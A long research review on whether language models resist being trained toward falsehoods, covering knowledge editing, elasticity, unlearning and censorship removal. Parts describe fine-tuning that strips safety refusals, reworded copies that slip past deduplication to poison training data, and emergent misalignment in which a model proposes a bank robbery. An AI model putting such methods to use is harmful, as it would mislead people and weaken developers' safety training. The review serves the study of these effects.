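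The 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues gives a strong reason to doubt that poor ripple effects are a sign of the model's other knowledge resisting a false claim. They trained a small model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects what job they probably have. The researchers then edited upstream facts, such as someone's university, and calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude about the rest.

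The edits succeeded every time. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It had answered 97% of those related questions correctly before the edits. No fact in this world was backed by scientific authority or connected real-world knowledge, so the failure must have come from the editing method or the model's limited ability to draw inferences. The model had only 83 million parameters, and a more capable one might have done better.

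AlphaEdit didn't solve the problem in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Slocum and colleagues split each description of a false world into single-sentence claims and had Claude rewrite them as substitutions. The edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim but not a coherent belief, and they failed when challenged. Training on synthetic documents did much better on the same tests for most claims. A well-known fact can thus be hard to replace throughout the model even when it is easy to overwrite in one sentence, although AlphaEdit was built for isolated substitutions rather than detailed stories.

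Short-answer tests can easily miss this. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues found that an edit's score on such tests is only very weakly related to how well it holds up in longer writing.

### When there is no right answer

Some questions about an edit's ripple effects have no correct answer because the edit doesn't settle them. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, did workers move it there, or did Gustave Eiffel build it there? Was it still the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair, and if so, which city held the fair? Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds, and it gets worse as the edited fact becomes more fundamental. If the moon were made of cheese, one possibility is that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

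Comparing the two directions is seriously difficult because the consequences of a false edit are hard to check. When an edit corrects an error, researchers can usually look up its consequences in the real world. For a false edit, someone has to invent them, and well-known facts tend to have the most. A model could therefore score worse on a false edit because its graders imagined different consequences. The universe contexts behind synthetic documents avoid much of this problem by describing the false world in detail.

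It is also unclear how far a single edit should move a model. In the artificial world, Hase and colleagues used a Bayesian model that treats each sentence as an observation. If N observations support the old answer and n support the new one, the probability of the new answer is

p(new) = (1 + n) / (M + N + n)

where M is the number of possible answers, each of which starts with one imaginary observation. The new answer overtakes the old one only when n exceeds N. An ideal reasoner should thus demand more evidence before giving up a well-supported fact, much as the toy model needs more false pages when there are more true ones. An ordinary edit request, such as "The Space Needle is in London", comes with no source and no amount of evidence, so there is no standard for judging whether a model that only partly accepts it has changed too little.

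Hase and colleagues also question whether models have beliefs to edit, since a model trained on many people's writing may simulate different speakers. Smolin and Wilder weaken that objection for the most capable models, whose answers mostly fit a single underlying belief, but they didn't test edited models. Researchers can measure whether an edit changes a model's answer without deciding whether the model has beliefs. But before they call an edit hard because the rest of the model's knowledge didn't change accordingly, they need to specify what should have changed.

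## Does a model trained from scratch prefer truth to error?

In most experiments so far, the model had already been trained on far more text supporting the true answer than contradicting it. When such a model resists learning a falsehood, it's hard to tell whether truth itself has an advantage or the true answer was just more common. Training a new model on equal amounts of true and false text separates these explanations. In the most careful experiments of this kind, truth had a modest advantage over errors that varied unpredictably, but usually none over errors that followed a consistent rule.

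### The compression argument

There is a theoretical reason to expect next-word training to favour the truth. A program that uses a model's predictions can store a word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Lowering the loss therefore amounts to compressing the text. The description length of a text is the number of bits in the shortest complete description of it, and a description that uses a model has two parts:

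description length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the text with the model's help

A rule is worth including in the model if it saves more bits than it takes to state. True statements support one another, so a few rules often cover many of them, as the rules of arithmetic do for any number of sums. Unrelated errors have no such rules, so a model has to memorise them one by one. If 5,000 problems each come with a wrong answer picked at random from twelve possibilities, recording the picks takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits per problem, which is about 18,000 bits for the whole set. A consistent mistake, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, takes one short rule however many problems there are.

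So a model with limited capacity should learn the truths and most consistent mistakes, and fail to learn the random errors. But it won't necessarily give the truth more probability than its share of the training data. If half the solutions to a problem in the data are right, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right one a probability of 0.5, however hard the wrong ones are to store. A model that can't store which error goes with which problem can spread the other 0.5 over all the plausible errors, which makes each error improbable but leaves the right solution at 0.5.

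### How to measure a preference for truth

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the compression argument by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. For example, a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

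The usual test measures how often a model gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose an error can take ten equally likely forms, and a model has learned only that half the solutions are right. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the right answer wins every comparison by ten to one, even though the model gives truth and error equal weight overall. The right answer would still win with only two equally likely errors, since each would get 0.25.

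Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error that could have appeared:

share of the right answer = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all N forms)

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, and it stays at 50% whatever N is. Only a share above 50% is evidence that a model favours the truth.

| Model size | Random errors: right answer beats the error in the text | Random errors: share of the right answer | One coherent rule: share of the right answer |
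|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors. A separate set of problems, built differently, gave 59.4%. In the earlier toy model, where an answer's probability settles at its share of the text, 59.0% corresponds to about 144 correct solutions for every 100 wrong ones. This advantage is real but small compared with the lead a typical consensus fact has in ordinary text.

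The smaller models had low shares because they had not learned the mathematics well enough and gave some of their probability to answers that never appeared in training, so the low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors, the right answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The shares for the coherent rule are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When the solutions were equally long, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

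The models' answers differed more than their preferences did. When they always chose the most probable next symbol, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Much of this gap is probably due to the same effect that makes pairwise comparisons misleading. Random errors are spread over different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most probable single answer even if the errors together are just as probable.

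### Errors that a model can predict

"Random" and "coherent" are the two ends of a scale. Krestnikov explored the middle by changing how the error for each problem in the training text was chosen, using larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters). The measure still summed over the same set of about 17 possible errors.

| How the text selected its error | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
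| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem | 47.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One coherent rule, for comparison | 49.3–50.7% |

The easier it was to predict which error would appear, the smaller the right answer's share of the probability became. Where that share was 43–45%, the right answer was still more probable than the specific error that the text would have used, with 64–72% of the probability split between the two. In the 474-million-parameter models, roughly 43% went to the right answer, 24% to the predicted error and the remaining third to other errors. The saved results don't show whether the models shifted towards the false answers or were just less certain of the right one.

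Frequency mattered a lot when the errors were coherent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs. With 80% false solutions, this rose to 90%. These figures measure how often the false solution was ahead, not how probable it was, and because each problem had only one false form, they can't result from probability being divided among several errors. Random errors were much less effective. An 86-million-parameter model that saw four different random errors for every correct solution gave the right answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that copying frequencies would give. That leaves at most 16% on average for each error.

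### Why compression remains an interpretation

If compression explains these results, a model should prefer the truth more strongly when the false rule takes more bits to describe. Krestnikov argued in the first version of the paper that this happens, but withdrew the claim in the revised version.

One experiment behind that claim raised the number of false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the right answer's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. The higher win rate came entirely from splitting the errors. The other experiment used a single false rule that added an amount looked up in a table, and lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. Measured against only the error in the text, the right answer's share rose from 56% to 72%. Measured against every error the rule could have produced, it fell from 56% to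 51%. Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models favour the truth at every size, and now treats compression as one possible interpretation of the gap between random and coherent errors. (Elasticity, the proposed tendency of a model to return to the behaviour its larger, earlier training supports, also draws on compression theory.)

The one-entry table is also an exception to the main finding. It is a single consistent rule, yet the right answer got 55.6% of the probability against the rule's answer at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One guess is that the false solutions themselves contained a lot of evidence for ordinary arithmetic, because the rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the rest correct.

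Another result fits that guess. When coherent errors came with steps that checked them against other kinds of problem, the smallest models preferred the truth in 71% of pairs and the 86-million-parameter models in 61%, compared with about half without the checks. The evidence is weak because it comes only from the pairwise test, but it suggests that models are less likely to prefer a false rule when it has to be consistent with other kinds of problem.

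It is unclear how far these results carry over to consensus facts in general. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out a consistent falsehood here either. Random replacements have too many possible forms to measure in the same way, so the evidence that truth has a modest advantage comes only from mathematics. Compression should also help most in mathematics, since no short rule produces the capitals of Europe, and storing "Marseille" as the capital of France takes about as much space as storing "Paris". Even the largest of these models, at three billion parameters, is tiny compared with current frontier models.

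### Agreement between many sources

Truth could also win because people who are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. *Transcendence* (2024) argues that a model trained on many people's work implicitly takes a majority vote among them, which can make it better than any one of them. The vote depends on how the model picks its answer. At a setting called temperature, T, the chance of picking answer i is

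pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the right answer and 0.008 to each of a hundred different errors. At a sampling temperature of 1, it gives the right answer 20% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 86% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it nearly always does.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with 100 simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

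Real errors are often shared. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which deals with data collected from scientific papers, gives the example of a wrong value that spreads through a chain of citations. The wrong value can end up appearing more often than the correct one, and then no purely statistical check can identify it. Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model can do well despite shared misconceptions if people write more about the subjects they know. Experts would then produce most of the text on their subject, so the model would again learn the truth because it appears more often.

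Copying makes a single source look like many. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that at least 19% of 200,000 news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They also asked models to judge false claims about invented people, based on news reports in the prompt. One model, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims after a single report and 90% after three identical copies from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none when told in a note that all the copies came from one source.

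Next-word training has no built-in way to discount copies of a claim, so each copy pushes the model further towards it. Developers often remove near-identical text before training, but Metales and colleagues found that a standard detector caught none of the articles that language models had reworded. Someone could therefore use a language model to restate one falsehood in thousands of ways, get past such a filter, and make the falsehood look widely accepted.

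### Clusters of reliable authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn to recognise types of author. Reliable authors resemble one another in style and in what they assert, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona". If it infers that persona from a question, it can answer as those authors would. This could explain how a model answers correctly even when most pages on a subject are wrong, which a majority vote among answers can't explain.

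To test whether such clusters matter, the researchers trained small models from scratch on equations written by simulated authors. Each mathematical operator had a true meaning and a false one. In one dataset, some authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and others used it at most 20% of the time for every operator. In the other, each author was right about different operators, so no group was reliable on all of them. The researchers then tested how the model continued an equation by a mostly truthful author when the equation used an operator that was new to that author. The model predicted the true meaning if its training data included a reliable group. Otherwise, it tended to predict the false meaning, because the most similar author in the training data had been wrong about that operator.

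The models also represented both answers internally. Simple classifiers trained on the activations just before the answer recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false one in 79–96%, whichever type of author the equation came from. If large models also represent both the truth and the popular misconception, changing their answers might only require changing which one they select, and that could be easy in both directions.

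Joshi and colleagues tried both directions on a larger model. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, on about 650 TruthfulQA questions with either true or false answers. They then tested it on unrelated questions.

| Test | Truthful answers before | After training on true answers | After training on false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, graded by a model | 39% | 74% | 10% |
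| TruthfulQA, graded by people | 32% | 58% | 7% |
| Other misconceptions, graded by people | 54% | 59% | 31% |

Training on false answers had the larger effect on all three tests, relative to how far the scores could move in each direction. On the third test, it removed 43% of the truthful answers, while training on true answers removed only 11% of the untruthful ones. These results show no sign that training away from consensus is harder. But the questions invite popular misconceptions, so the false answers were probably quite likely before this training, and the results might differ for facts that nobody disputes.

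The persona account explains how a model could distinguish truth from falsehood, which isn't the same as favouring truth. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated what a model gains from the distinction when true statements appear together and false ones do too. If a share ρ of passages is true, knowing which type a passage is saves up to

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

on the next statement. That is one bit when half the passages are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even in the second case, small models learned the distinction, though only after about 7,500 batches of training, long after they had memorised the individual facts. They used it to predict falsehoods better as well as truths. Llama 3 behaves similarly. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct ending about 4.5 times less probable.

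Joshi and colleagues also caution that the features defining a persona may be superficial. A model may be detecting careful prose rather than careful thinking.

### Formal-looking text

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of biographical details, one written like a newspaper and the other like a novel. After training on both equally often, Llama 2 gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 64% of comparisons. It also preferred newspapers to social media posts, and correct spelling to poor spelling, in about 60% of comparisons. Within one family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

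The researchers think that models learn to favour whichever style usually agrees with the rest of the text. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported one version or the other. When both versions had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine biographies supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's, the models came to prefer novels, even for people the added biographies didn't cover.

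Models can learn which statements are reliable from markers with no inherent meaning. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) put one of two random strings before statements about which famous person an alias stood for. One string always marked statements that were consistent with the rest of the training data, and the other always marked statements that weren't. When the researchers trained the model on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable string. The effect was small but stronger in larger models.

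In principle, then, a false page that looks unreliable should be harder to learn from, but Slocum and colleagues' results with synthetic documents suggest that this matters little once there is enough false text. Those documents had little competition from new text that supported the truth, whereas the newspapers and novels contradicted each other directly, so style may matter mainly when conflicting texts are otherwise evenly matched. Repetition can also outweigh a source's apparent reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information in their prompts. The models generally favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

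### Scattered lies and a coherent false world

This suggests that the number of falsehoods in the training text matters less than how much they agree with one another. Suppose an update contains 1,000 pages about baking cakes, of which 400 say 350°F and 600 are wrong. If all 600 say 450°F, the false answer leads by 60% to 40%. If they are spread evenly over twelve wrong temperatures, each appears on 5% of the pages, and 350°F is eight times as common as any of them. A model that copies these frequencies will favor 450°F in the first case and 350°F in the second.

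This fits the finding that synthetic documents implant a claim better when they are consistent with one another. It also means that the experiments on training models away from consensus mostly use the type of falsehood over which truth has the least advantage. A developer who trains a model on 450°F repeats one wrong temperature, so the original answer gains no advantage from agreement among sources or from the difficulty of memorising random errors.

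However, a set of false claims also has to fit with everything else the model learns. That may be part of why synthetic documents implanted false news reports more deeply than a false law of gravity, although the law also had a lower prior probability. To isolate the effect of agreement between the false pages, researchers could choose false claims to which a model assigns equally low probability and train it on the same number of pages for each. The pages for some claims would agree on one story, while the pages for others would contradict each other.

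## Is it easier to return a model to what it first learned than to move it away?

In the toy model, earlier training only sets the starting point. Some researchers think it also makes models tend to return to what they learned first.

Models often go back to earlier behaviour after very little training. But they go back to whatever the earlier text supported, which isn't always the consensus, and much of the evidence for a pull toward earlier behaviour has other explanations.

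### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, named this tendency elasticity. Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (such as the pretraining text), a smaller one D₂ (such as a fine-tuning set), and a small amount of new text. If D₁ is k times as large as D₂, then as the new text grows,

change in fit to D₂ ≈ constant × k × change in fit to D₁

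where "fit" means how well the model compresses a dataset. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, new text should do roughly 1,000 times as much damage to the model's fit to the fine-tuning set.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both springs, and the stiffer one stretches less.

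The proof represents each dataset as a tree of possible responses. It assumes that the model learns this tree exactly down to some depth, that the datasets are unrelated, and that the probabilities in all of them follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues name the last assumption as their main theoretical limitation. For consensus facts, the assumption that the datasets are unrelated may matter more, because the theorem doesn't cover a fact that appears in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning set.

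The factor k has a simple source. If the model fits the combined text as well as possible, its total loss is at a minimum, where a small change in the model makes almost no difference to the total:

|D₁| · ΔL₁ + |D₂| · ΔL₂ ≈ 0

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the datasets, and ΔL₁ and ΔL₂ are the changes in average loss on each. The loss on the smaller dataset therefore changes k times as much, but in the opposite direction. This conflicts with the theorem, in which the fit to both datasets gets worse. The proof reaches that result by dropping a term about as large as the one it keeps. So a little new text will erode what a model learned in fine-tuning if the text resembles the pretraining text, but will reinforce it if the text resembles the fine-tuning set.

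The theorem also assumes the model trained on all the text at once. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and a newly fine-tuned model fits the fine-tuning set much better than a model trained on everything together would. It might well return toward what it learned in pretraining, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Training forward and backward

Ji and colleagues first tested what they call resistance. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for one pass through a dataset and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, after each third of the data. They then had the checkpoints answer new prompts and trained them on one another's answers. Training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers moves it forward, in the direction of the fine-tuning, and training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers moves it backward.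 The table gives the training loss for each direction, averaged over the three models.

| Fine-tuning data | Checkpoints 1 and 2: backward / forward | Checkpoints 2 and 3: backward / forward | Checkpoints 1 and 3: backward / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.197 / 0.218 | 0.212 / 0.259 | 0.195 / 0.243 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.191 / 0.205 | 0.179 / 0.184 | 0.208 / 0.262 |
| BeaverTails (safe replies) | 0.242 / 0.247 | 0.233 / 0.248 | 0.253 / 0.273 |

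The backward loss was lower in all 27 individual comparisons, which Ji and colleagues take as evidence that going back is easier.

But training loss is a questionable measure of difficulty. When a model starts training on text that another model wrote, its average loss is

loss = unpredictability of the text + mismatch between the two models

The first term is the text's entropy and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence. If later checkpoints write less predictable answers, the forward loss will be higher even when the two directions are equally hard.

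The table allows a rough check. If unpredictability were the whole explanation, the gap between checkpoints 1 and 3 should roughly equal the sum of the other two gaps. For the safety data, both are about 0.02. For TruthfulQA the gap is 0.05 and the sum is 0.02, and for Alpaca the gap is 0.05 and the sum is 0.07, so something else must be affecting those two datasets, even if it is only noise. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would measure the mismatch better.

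Loss also doesn't measure how many documents or training steps a developer would have to pay for. And all the checkpoints come from one short fine-tuning run, so going backward returns a model only to a slightly earlier point in that run, not to its pretrained state.

### Why the most heavily trained models fell furthest

The second experiment, on what Ji and colleagues call rebound, comes closer to measuring how much training it takes to change a model. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe replies in the other. Scores fell steeply with the first few negative examples and then levelled off. The models trained on the most positive examples started with the highest scores and ended with the lowest.

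Negative examples push hardest on the models that assign them the lowest probability, which explains the steep fall but not why the models that started highest ended lowest. In the toy model, two copies that train on the same text follow the same path from different points, so the copy that starts higher stays higher. The extra positive training must have made the real models easier to move. Thousands of film reviews may teach a model to treat "favourable" and "unfavourable" as two settings of one switch, which a few examples can then flip.

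Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of a small model, TinyLlama, that had more pretraining. Elasticity predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that these models learn more from a few examples of any kind. Ji and colleagues found the same rebound when they reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so good behaviour isn't uniquely easy to undo.

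A newer theory explains rebound through the model's current habits, not the size of its pretraining dataset. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of each training step into a driving force from the new text and a rebound force from the model itself. In the simplest version, the rebound force is

−a · Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) · Σ qⱼ²

where a is the probability that the model responds as its developer wants, pᵢ is the share of each form among those responses, and qⱼ is the share of each form among the rest. A negative value helps any training that pushes away from the desired behaviour. Suppose a is 0.9 and the undesired responses take ten equally likely forms. If the desired response is always the same stock phrase, the force is −0.89. If it also takes ten equally likely forms, the force is only −0.08.

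If Huang and colleagues are right, narrow habits are easier to reverse than varied ones. Slocum and colleagues found that models apply an implanted claim more widely after training on varied documents. That variety might also make the claim harder to remove, but their experiments didn't test this.

Huang and colleagues also found that a model that had lost a learned behaviour could relearn it faster than it had first learned it. This held for safety training, sentiment, and emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data causes broad harmful behaviour. So a model may return easily to anything it has learned before, even something it learned in a short fine-tuning run.

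### When the earlier text was wrong

The TruthfulQA results are the most relevant to consensus facts, because fine-tuning on accurate answers means that "forward" is toward the consensus. Forward training had the higher loss in all nine comparisons, by 13% on average. If loss measures difficulty, training toward the consensus was harder than training away from it.

Elasticity predicts this result, because pretraining text contains the misconceptions that the questions elicit. A built-in preference for truth would produce the opposite result. Joshi and colleagues' experiment, which fine-tuned a model on TruthfulQA answers, also supports elasticity. Neither result is strong evidence. A model trained on TruthfulQA also learns the style of its answers, which may account for some of the extra loss.

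If there is a pull, it is toward the earlier data, and toward the consensus only where that data supports it. Such a pull would make it easier to restore 350°F but harder to correct a popular myth.

### Restoring a fact after training it away

The most direct test would be to implant a falsehood in a model and then count how many true documents it takes to remove it. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small student project by Le-Cascarino, took this approach with 34 questions, following them through an insertion phase and a reversal phase. That is too few to establish whether insertion or reversal generally takes more training, and a limited search up to December 2026 found no larger study.

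Even a large difference in how much training the two directions need would be easy to misread. In the toy model, raising the probability of a false claim from 0.01 to 0.99 takes 108 units of training, while bringing it back down to 0.5 takes only 5.6. The return takes about one-nineteenth as much training, even though the toy model has no memory of the truth. Most of the 108 units go toward raising the false claim's probability after it is already the more likely answer. If each direction starts with its target answer at 0.01 and stops at 0.5, both take the same amount of training.

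A restored answer can also be less secure than the original, as it was in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capital cities.

If models generally tended to return to what they first learned, training on unrelated text might also restore the true answers. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, then fine-tuned it on other material, such as web pages or film reviews, after removing text that shared key words with the edited facts. The model lost many of the edits, but kept about 80% of a comparison set of facts from pretraining through both the editing and the fine-tuning. However, it rarely returned to the true answers to the edited questions. The table shows what happened with one prompt, "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by".

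| Stage | Leading answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99% |
| After 0.4 passes through the unrelated text | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
| After two passes | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

Training on the unrelated text removed the edit, but the model's list of plausible companies no longer included Microsoft. This is evidence against a general tendency to return to the original answer, although the filtering may have contributed by removing text that mentioned Microsoft.

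The pretrained facts survived fine-tuning better than the edited ones, even though the model was less confident in them. The pretrained answers had an average probability of about 60%, and the edited ones above 99%. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last few layers, far from the one they had edited, the edits lasted as well as the pretrained facts. The edits therefore seem to be fragile because each is stored in one place, where later training can easily disturb it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) likewise found that updating all the weights removed many more edits than LoRA did. In one case, though, fine-tuning on unrelated questions raised the success rate of 1,000 edits by 3.4 percentage points, because some edits that had failed began to work.

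Research on unlearning provides better evidence that a little training can return a model to what it first learned. Unlearning is training that aims to remove knowledge from a model, and researchers test it by checking how easily the knowledge returns. The test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses only 50 documents. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge returns with enough further training whichever unlearning method researchers use, so the methods differ mainly in how long they delay it. Training on the forgotten examples restored the knowledge much more effectively than training on indirect substitutes.

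Sometimes the facts return even when the new text doesn't contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on similarly structured sentences about other people or things could bring them back. A model can't learn a fact from text that leaves it out, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

The document counts in these studies don't show how many documents each task requires. The 50 used to restore a true fact is a deliberately small number, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) and other studies use a generous 40,000 to implant a false one. Unlearning also doesn't have to replace the old answer with a rival, whereas implanting 450°F creates one that the true answer then has to become more likely than.

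### Why a few examples can undo refusals

The loss of refusals is the clearest case of a model returning easily to what it first learned. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and researchers have shown since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove this behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety.

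The paper's experiments show that the problem persists in newer models and doesn't require harmful data. After fine-tuning on 3,000 ordinary instruction-following examples chosen at random, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% in a Llama model. With examples that had only a moderate effect on the weights, the rates were 5.8% for Qwen and 4.9% for Llama.

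The examples that pulled hardest also left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. Bach and colleagues found only modest evidence that these examples also pushed the weights back toward their pretrained values, with a small effect in the final layers and none in the middle ones.

Refusals probably have much less support in the earlier data than consensus facts do. Bach and colleagues note that pretraining text usually lacks safety constraints, so a model's habit of refusing depends mostly on a relatively small amount of later training. The boiling point of water, by contrast, appears in textbooks, cookbooks and laboratory manuals, and later training rarely contradicts it. (Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, so that there is less harmful behaviour to return to.)

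The amount of support is unlikely to be the only difference. Refusal is one habit that covers thousands of requests, so a few examples can change it everywhere, whereas ten pages about cake temperatures won't change what a model says about gravity. Refusals also depend heavily on how a reply begins, and the early words usually carry the most weight in the equations of Huang and colleagues. Finally, a model that refuses a request may already be able to fulfil it, in which case it doesn't have to learn anything new to stop refusing. A model that says to bake a cake at 350°F has to learn a new association before it will say 450°F.

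### The retraining of DeepSeek R1

A politically censored language model may refuse a question or answer it falsely. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often evades questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or repeats the Chinese government's position. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer these questions and released the result as R1 1776.

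According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts, in several languages, that had triggered censorship. It did not disclose where its replacement answers came from. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's description of the model, reports that the company tested it on more than 1,000 examples and that it lost no mathematical or reasoning ability.

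Microsoft made another retrained version, *MAI-DS-R1*, using about 350,000 examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 on safety. It responded to 99.3% of test prompts on previously blocked topics, the same rate as R1 1776. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse on a test of mathematics in Chinese.

The retraining seems to have mostly released facts that R1 already had. Microsoft used R1 itself to write the answers for its training data, so R1 must have been able to produce many of them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 frequently censored topics, and in nearly all of them the reasoning contained more of the relevant terms. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored only about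 13% of them. (Choosing prompts on which R1 had failed probably exaggerates the difference.)

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found similar hidden knowledge in two Qwen3 models. The models often made false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong but occasionally answered correctly. Fine-tuning them to be honest about unrelated subjects made their answers about the censored subjects more truthful, but none of the techniques tested eliminated the false claims.

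If most of the pretraining text describes these events accurately, the model learned the consensus first, which would make it easier to return to. A model whose pretraining text mostly repeated the official account might be much harder to correct.

Some of the retraining may also have been fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. A copy compressed by rounding its weights to eight bits refused to discuss 10 groups of topics that the full-precision model would discuss. The problem was gone by April 2025. Rounding normally changes each weight only slightly, so the full-precision model may have been only a little more likely to give an uncensored answer than to refuse.

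None of this shows which direction takes less training. DeepSeek has not disclosed the data that taught R1 to censor, so there is nothing to compare the 40,000 prompts with. Microsoft used almost nine times as many examples on biased topics as Perplexity used prompts but got the same response rate, so at least one of the datasets was probably larger than necessary. The companies also tested mainly whether the models would answer, not whether they would defend the facts when challenged. A fair comparison would start with a model that nobody had trained to censor, train it to give the official account and then train it back, recording the smallest number of examples that worked in each direction.

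## What else changes in a model trained against what it knows?

A developer who trains a model to say 450°F will probably check that it does, and perhaps that it still does well on general tests, but a model can pass both checks and still have changed for the worse. In several experiments, models trained on wrong answers, even harmless ones, went on to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, while copies trained on matching true answers did not.

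This is the best-supported difference between the two directions so far. But it may depend more on whether the training data contradict what the model has already learned than on whether the data are false, so correcting a model's outdated facts could carry some of the same risk.

### Malicious behaviour from harmless errors

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on incorrect car maintenance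 advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned.

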